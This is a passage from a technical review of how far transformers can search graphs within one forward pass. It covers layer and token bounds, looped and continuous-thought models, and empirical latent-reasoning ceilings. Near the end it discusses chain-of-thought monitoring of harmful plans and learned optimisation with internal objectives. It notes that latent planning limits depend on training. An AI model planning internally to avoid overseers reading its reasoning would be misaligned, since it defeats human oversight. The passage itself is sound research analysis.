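Altabaa and colleagues obtained much worse results with four-layer transformers of width 256. They trained on graphs with 8 to 256 vertices, using between 256 and 65,536 examples and five random starts for each setting. They rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0% and perfect performance 100%. No run reached the 90% they required to call a size solved on either directed or undirected reachability, even for graphs with eight vertices.

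All six theories they compared that apply to graph tasks predict that reachability is hard. The failure agrees with that prediction but is weak evidence for it, because the theories concern graphs of growing size. A directed graph with eight vertices has only 56 possible edges, so a single token of width 256 has more than enough coordinates for all of them. The models also failed to learn to check whether a given edge was in the list, which takes a single lookup. They learned that task only when training supplied an answer for every edge instead of one answer per graph. A model that cannot learn to look up an edge has little chance of learning to join edges into paths, so the obstacle was probably training rather than depth.

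The *k*-hop results are similar. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky's four-layer models solved four hops, but Altabaa and colleagues' models solved two hops only at the smallest input size and did not solve three hops at any size. One possible reason is that Altabaa and colleagues treated each number of hops as a separate task, so their models, unlike the earlier ones, did not train on a mixture of short and long chains.

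Altabaa and colleagues also tested whether models trained on inputs of up to size 32 could handle sizes up to 256. They combined three model sizes with nine ways of encoding positions, for 27 configurations. Five of these succeeded on one hop, but none did on two hops, three hops or reachability. Five pretrained language models also failed at reachability on graphs with 128 vertices when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning, although they could easily check for a single edge.

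None of these experiments varied depth to see how far a model could search in a graph. Ye and colleagues tested this more directly when they measured the limits of 9 and 27 edges, but they covered only two depths and graphs of up to 64 vertices.

### Learning proofs and existence proofs

The constructions for long paths differ in how much is known about training.

| Result | Suitable weights exist | Training finds them |
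|---|---|---|
| *k*-fold composition in log₂ *k* + 1 layers | proved | proved for a simplified transformer and training data that includes short chains |
| Undirected connectivity up to diameter 3ᴸ | proved | partly proved: degree weights vanish under the dominance condition |
| *k*-hop task in about log₂ *k* layers | proved | no proof, but small models succeeded |
| Directed reachability in 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 18 layers | proved | no proof, and no experiment with this construction |
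| Connected components and search tasks by simulating parallel algorithms | proved | no proof |

Wang and colleagues' theorem on *k*-fold composition is the strongest learning result here because it also bounds the number of examples, but it covers single chains without forks. Ma and Sojoudi's result is for a depth-first search that the model writes out. For directed graphs with forks, the evidence that training can find a fast search within a forward pass is experimental and comes mainly from the models in which Saparov and colleagues found path merging.

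## How large a search one forward pass can hold

The size of a search that fits into one forward pass depends on the model's depth, its width and the number of tokens it can read. Merrill and Sabharwal's best-known estimates are based on depth alone, but the number of tokens limits their construction long before the number of layers does.

### Layers and tokens

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for reachability takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ layers on a graph with *n* vertices. A 32-layer model can therefore handle up to 128 vertices, and an 80-layer model such as Llama 3.1 70B can handle up to 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion.

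The simplified corollary, *n* ≤ 2^((*d* − 20)/2) for a model of depth *d*, gives half of each figure, or 64 vertices for 32 layers and about 1.07 billion for 80. It avoids rounding by replacing ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ with the upper bound log₂ *n* + 1. When *n* is a power of two, ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ equals log₂ *n*, so the corollary counts one round of doubling that the model doesn't need.

For regular languages, by contrast, the paper's estimates are higher than its theorem guarantees because they ignore the rounding. The paper gives limits of 107 symbols for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, but the theorem guarantees only 64 and 262,144.

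The number of tokens also limits the size of the graph. The construction uses *n*² + *n*³ tokens, plus at most 2*n* to name the source and the target. That is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 vertices and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal do not compare these numbers with the context length of real models, but a context of one million tokens has room for 99 vertices (980,100 tokens) and not for 100 (1,010,000). The construction needs 32 layers for any graph with 65 to 128 vertices, so layers beyond the 32nd don't help at this context length. Doubling the number of vertices adds only two layers but requires about eight times as many tokens.

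An ordinary language model would handle smaller graphs because of its causal mask. If every layer gets its own copy of the input to work around the mask, a million tokens are enough for only about 32 vertices.

### Pointers and sets

Following a single chain takes much less computation. Each token stores one pointer, and *k* hops take about ⌈log₂ *k*⌉ + 2 layers without padding. A million-token context can hold a chain of at most a million hops, which would take about 22 layers. A 32-layer model is therefore deep enough, in principle, to follow any such chain that fits in its context.

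When a graph has forks, each vertex needs *n* bits to record a set of vertices, since *n* vertices have 2ⁿ possible subsets. Merrill and Sabharwal spread these bits over many narrow tokens, but a model that keeps a whole set at one token needs room for all *n* bits in that token. Ma and Sojoudi apply the same counting argument to the set of vertices that a depth-first search has visited.

A vector of 4,096 coordinates with 16 bits each contains 65,536 bits, so it can store an arbitrary set of at most 65,536 vertices, and only if the model uses every bit and stores nothing else. A model that has learned the regularities of its graphs may need far less width than this worst case. On a line, for example, one number describes everything reachable from a vertex, and on a two-dimensional grid two numbers do.

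### What does not grow exponentially

The length of the paths that a model can follow grows exponentially with the number of layers, but the model can search only the vertices that are in its input before the first layer runs. It can follow a path of a million edges in a few dozen layers only if all million edges are in the input.

An explicit graph's vertices and edges are listed in the input, whereas an implicit graph is given only as a starting position and the rules for moving. A board game is an implicit graph. If a player has 30 legal moves at every turn, there are about 656 billion sequences of eight moves. Path doubling would cover eight moves in three rounds, but the last round joins paths at positions four moves from the start. There may be 810,000 of these positions, and for each one the model would need a record of what lies up to four moves beyond it. The prompt contains neither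 the positions nor the records. Fortune and Wyllie's simulation of ordinary machines had the same problem, except that it needed a large number of processors instead of tokens.

A model can still play a game well, because it can evaluate a position from patterns learned in training without listing the continuations. Ma and Sojoudi suggest that large trained models do a similar kind of approximate search, guided by heuristics, whereas their own construction performs an exact search to a fixed depth.

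Transformers of logarithmic depth probably cannot solve some problems even when the input lists everything. P is the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. NC is the part of P that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth growing as a fixed power of log *n*. Most theorists believe that P is larger than NC, though nobody has proved it. Merrill and Sabharwal note that unless the two are equal, these transformers cannot solve any P-complete problem, such as evaluating a circuit or testing whether a set of Horn clauses (rules such as "if A and B, then C") is free of contradiction.

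Rules with a single premise are edges in a graph, so deduction with such rules is reachability. When rules have two premises, each conclusion depends on two earlier ones. The deduction is no longer a path, and no single midpoint divides it into two halves that the model could work out separately. Two-player games have this structure even if the input lists every position. A player needs only one winning move on their own turn, but on the opponent's turn they must be able to win after every reply, so deciding who wins amounts to evaluating a circuit of OR and AND gates.

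### Looking ahead before each written step

With chain of thought, a search does not have to fit into a single forward pass. Ma and Sojoudi show how depth helps in this case. With *k* ≥ 3 layers, their model not only writes out a depth-first search, as the two-layer version does, but also checks before every move whether the target is within

*L* = 1 + 2^(*k* − 3)

steps. It considers all the unvisited neighbours of the current vertex. If the target is at most *L* − 1 steps from any of them, the model moves to the lowest-numbered neighbour for which this is true. Otherwise it makes an ordinary depth-first move.

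In one example, the graph is the chain 1→2→…→9 with the branch 3→10→11, and the search starts at vertex 1 with vertex 11 as its target. A depth-first search that tries lower-numbered vertices first continues from 3 to 9, returns to 3 and then enters the branch, which takes 16 moves in total. A three-layer model has *L* = 2. At vertex 3, it detects that vertex 10 is one step from the target, so it takes the branch immediately and reaches the target in four moves in total.

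The first layer stores both ends of each edge at one token and copies the target to every token. In the second layer, each edge's token collects one set of vertices one step beyond the edge's start and another set one step beyond its end. This layer also scores the ordinary depth-first moves. Each of the next *k* − 3 layers doubles the reach of both sets. The final layer gives the highest scores to the unvisited neighbours from which the target is in range.

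The construction keeps whole sets at each token, so its width grows linearly with the number of vertices *N*. Adding up the blocks of coordinates in the proof gives a width of 19*N* + 5, so a width of 4,096 allows at most 215 vertices. The construction also has no causal mask.

A less obvious requirement is numerical precision. The model stores each set as a list that counts the ways to reach each vertex, and each doubling layer can roughly square these counts. For 128 vertices, the proof's bound allows counts of 46 bits with five layers and about 1,900 bits with ten. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid this growth by turning every entry back into a yes or no in each round.

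The table shows what a graph with 128 vertices would require, according to the formulas in the proofs. Ten layers give Ma and Sojoudi's model a look-ahead of 129, which covers any path in a graph of this size.

| | Merrill and Sabharwal | Ma and Sojoudi | Pointer jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | any | any directed graph | single chain |
| Layers | 32 | 10 | 9 |
| Tokens | 2.1 million | 3 per edge, plus 4 | at least 128 |
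| Coordinates per token | constant | 2,437 | constant |
| Bits per coordinate | order of log *n* | up to about 1,900 | order of log *n* |

Looking ahead does not guarantee a shortest path. Suppose edges lead from *u* to *v*, from *u* to the target and from *v* to the target. With *L* = 2, both neighbours of *u* pass the test. If *v* has the lower number, the model goes there first and takes two moves to reach a target one edge away.

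A faster search in the worst case does not follow either. Ma and Sojoudi prove such a result only for a stronger rule, which picks the neighbour nearest to the target and counts only routes that avoid visited vertices. They define efficiency as the length of the shortest path divided by the number of moves made. If *n* vertices are reachable from the start and *n* ≥ *L* + 2, the stronger rule's worst-case efficiency is

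(*L* + 1) / (2*n* − *L* − 3)

For 128 vertices, this is about 1% with *L* = 2 and 35% with *L* = 65. Once *L* is at least 127, the search always takes a shortest path. In the worst case, the target is just out of range and all the remaining vertices lie on a long dead end that the search enters first. Ma and Sojoudi do not claim that their transformer follows this stronger rule, which requires comparing distances.

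Ma and Sojoudi also prove a result about training, but only for the two-layer search without look-ahead. All the training examples come from one small graph with its vertices renumbered in every possible way. In this graph, a short path leads to a hub with several neighbours, and the example search visits each neighbour and returns to the hub. Training adjusts only the attention scores in the second layer, because they set the first layer and the rest of the second by hand.

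When training starts from suitable small weights, the model's error approaches zero for every valid search on every directed graph with the same number of vertices. During training, the model's preference for unvisited neighbours grows about twice as fast as its tendency to return to the previous vertex, so it learns to backtrack only when no unvisited neighbours remain.

In an experiment with 16 vertices, Ma and Sojoudi tested the model on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs. The model was slowest to learn the states in which the current vertex had an edge back to the vertex the search had come from. These took about 500 times as much training as the others. No comparable result shows that training finds the doubling layers.

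### Loops and continuous thoughts

Looping removes the limit on depth but not on tokens. Running the loop 31 times instead of seven lets Merrill and Sabharwal's looped model handle 2.1 billion vertices instead of 128, but this requires about 10²⁸ tokens.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) combines looping with extra tokens in a different way. The input includes a fixed number of blocks of blank tokens, each meant to hold one step that would otherwise be written out in a chain of thought. There must be enough blocks for the longest chains in the data, so the space grows in proportion to the number of steps.

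Continuous chain of thought also adds steps after the prompt, but instead of choosing a token after each forward pass, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a two-layer transformer can solve directed reachability with about *D* of these continuous thoughts, where *D* is the graph's diameter. The model receives two candidate vertices, exactly one of which is reachable from the start, and has to choose the reachable one.

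Each thought holds a whole set of vertices. Let *V*꜀ be the set reachable from the start in at most *c* steps, and let *u*ᵥ be the vector for vertex *v*. In the construction, the vectors for different vertices are at right angles to each other, and thought number *c* is

(1/√|*V*꜀|) · (sum of *u*ᵥ over all *v* in *V*꜀)

The first layer stores both ends of each edge at one token. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every edge that starts at a vertex in its set and adds the vertices at the other ends. The element-wise network then removes weak traces of other vertices and gives the remaining vertices equal weight. At the end, the model picks whichever of the two candidates is more strongly present in the last thought.

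This search advances one edge per thought because it keeps a set only for the starting vertex. A path of 127 edges takes about 127 thoughts, or 254 sequential layers, compared with 32 for path doubling. In return, it needs no padding, although its width must be proportional to the vocabulary size. A deeper model could presumably go further in each thought by first enlarging the sets at the edge tokens, as Ma and Sojoudi's model does.

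Zhu and colleagues compare their *D* steps with the order of *n*² steps needed in the best earlier result for written chain of thought on a constant-depth model. Ma and Sojoudi's depth-first search has since reduced the latter to at most 2(*n* − 1) moves. Continuous thoughts therefore save many steps on graphs with a small diameter but few on long, thin ones.

Zhu and colleagues trained two-layer models with a width of 768 on questions that took three or four hops. Models that used continuous thoughts were almost always right. Models that wrote out their reasoning and models that answered directly both scored about 75%, where guessing would give 50%. A 12-layer model with written reasoning reached 83%.

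The trained vectors only partly matched the construction. At the first step, edges from reachable vertices received an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other edges. By the fourth step, the averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while edges on the correct path received 2.23. The model thus put increasingly more weight on one route instead of keeping an evenly weighted set.

Training may have encouraged this, because each stage trained the model to predict the next vertex on the correct path. But when Zhu and colleagues trained it to predict a random vertex at the right distance instead, the model did equally well and its thoughts looked similar. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how such training works and, according to Ma and Sojoudi, proves that two-layer transformers can learn the task.

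### How many steps language models manage without writing

Language models fall far short of these theoretical limits when they have to answer without written steps. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured this on star graphs like those of Saparov and colleagues, with several branches of equal length. The model must name the first vertex on the branch that ends at the target. Each branch is *m* edges long, and only its last vertex shows whether it is the correct one. For each model they trained, they used branches of only one length and gave feedback only on the final answer.

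| Model | Preparation | Longest branches above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 8 layers | trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | no examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | examples in the prompt | 7 |

A model passed if it did significantly better than guessing for at least one number of branches, so these figures do not mean that the models were reliable at those lengths. The best fine-tuned models stayed above chance on branches of up to eight edges when trained on shorter ones, but models trained directly on branches of six, seven or eight edges never did better than guessing.

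A lack of layers cannot explain this. As in Brinkmann and colleagues' trees, a model can work backwards from the target without facing a choice. If the small transformer climbed one edge per layer after the first, as their model did, its eight layers could handle branches of eight edges without doubling. It learned only branches of three edges, and adding layers did not help. Graph size does not explain the failure either, since Xu and colleagues report that models that solved larger graphs with shorter branches failed on a graph with two branches of six edges and only 13 vertices.

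The obstacle for the models was finding a search method. When training included the written steps, models solved branches of 20 edges after 20 updates. By gradually removing those steps from the training data, Xu and colleagues got the small transformer to solve two branches of six edges without written reasoning. Saparov and colleagues' models solved much longer searches. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the mix of short and long searches in those models' training data, an explanation consistent with the work on easy-to-hard training.

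The models seem to learn a search that runs backwards from the target. Xu and colleagues measured how much of the small transformer's attention to edges fell on the correct path. On stars with three or more branches, the share was well above what evenly spread attention would give when the model succeeded, and close to that level when it failed. On longer branches, 95% of the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B's errors were vertices on the correct branch but too far along. This fits a search that starts at the target and stops too soon, but it doesn't show whether the search moves one edge at a time or in growing jumps.

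Xu and colleagues see these limits as support for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful plans. If a model cannot plan far ahead internally, it has to write the plan down. The measurements are some evidence for this in models trained in the usual way. But treating seven or eight steps as a fixed limit would be risky, because the same experiments show that the training method makes a large difference.

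Models also struggle with short chains. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tests models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on up to a trillion tokens. Each question requires following one link in the prompt and then looking up a birth year, also in the prompt. Most models scored within five percentage points of the 33.3% expected from guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. By Xu and colleagues' criterion, a score of 50% could count as success at two hops.

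### Recalling facts is a different task

Many tests of "multi-hop reasoning" depend on facts that the prompt does not contain. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model must recall her birth year and then that year's host country.

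Combining facts stored in the weights differs from searching a prompt, where each fact has its own tokens, so any layer can read it and many tokens can join facts at the same time. A fact in the weights is available only in the layers that store it. If the model recalls the birth year in a late layer, the layers that could supply the host country may already have run. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies in which models retrieved the intermediate fact but their higher layers often failed to use it. A looped model can get around this by running the same layers again.

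Recall also offers more shortcuts. If the name and the answer appeared together in the training text, the model needs no intermediate step, so Yang and colleagues excluded questions where this might have happened. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the assumption that successive hops occupy successive layers, and describes cases where a model seems to recall the later fact directly.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules out shortcuts by teaching models invented facts. Models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts without writing out steps, but could when one of the facts was real. A model can therefore fail at two hops of recall and still succeed at several hops in a graph it can read, and neither result predicts the other.

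### Whether this counts as internal search

In computer science, following edges outwards from a vertex is search by definition. Work on learned optimisation uses the word more narrowly. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) were concerned with trained models that themselves search a range of options for one that does well on an objective represented inside the model. It is debatable whether computing reachable sets and then choosing a step meets this description.

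Ma and Sojoudi's last layer comes close to it. The options are the neighbours of the current vertex, the criterion is whether the target is within range, and the model picks a neighbour that meets it. If the target in the prompt changes, the same weights produce a different choice. They also work on graphs that were not in the training data, so the model cannot have memorised the choice.

Most of the computation in these constructions does not depend on the target. Merrill and Sabharwal's looped layers fill in the same table regardless of the source and target, and only the final layer looks up the relevant entry. The model never produces or compares candidate plans. One could describe it as computing a fixed function of a graph, as a model might when sorting a list.

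The choice between these readings depends partly on whether "search" refers to a procedure or to its result. If path doubling stores distances, it finds the shortest of what may be exponentially many routes without listing them, because it keeps only the best length for each pair of vertices. This is optimisation if judged by its result, even though the model never examines the routes as separate options.

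The trained models are more goal-directed than Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. The models often search from the goal, so the goal affects which information they combine as well as which answer they look up at the end. But in all these experiments the goal is a vertex named in the prompt. The work on learned optimisation is mainly about objectives that a model acquires in training and pursues across many tasks, and a reachability test cannot detect such an objective.
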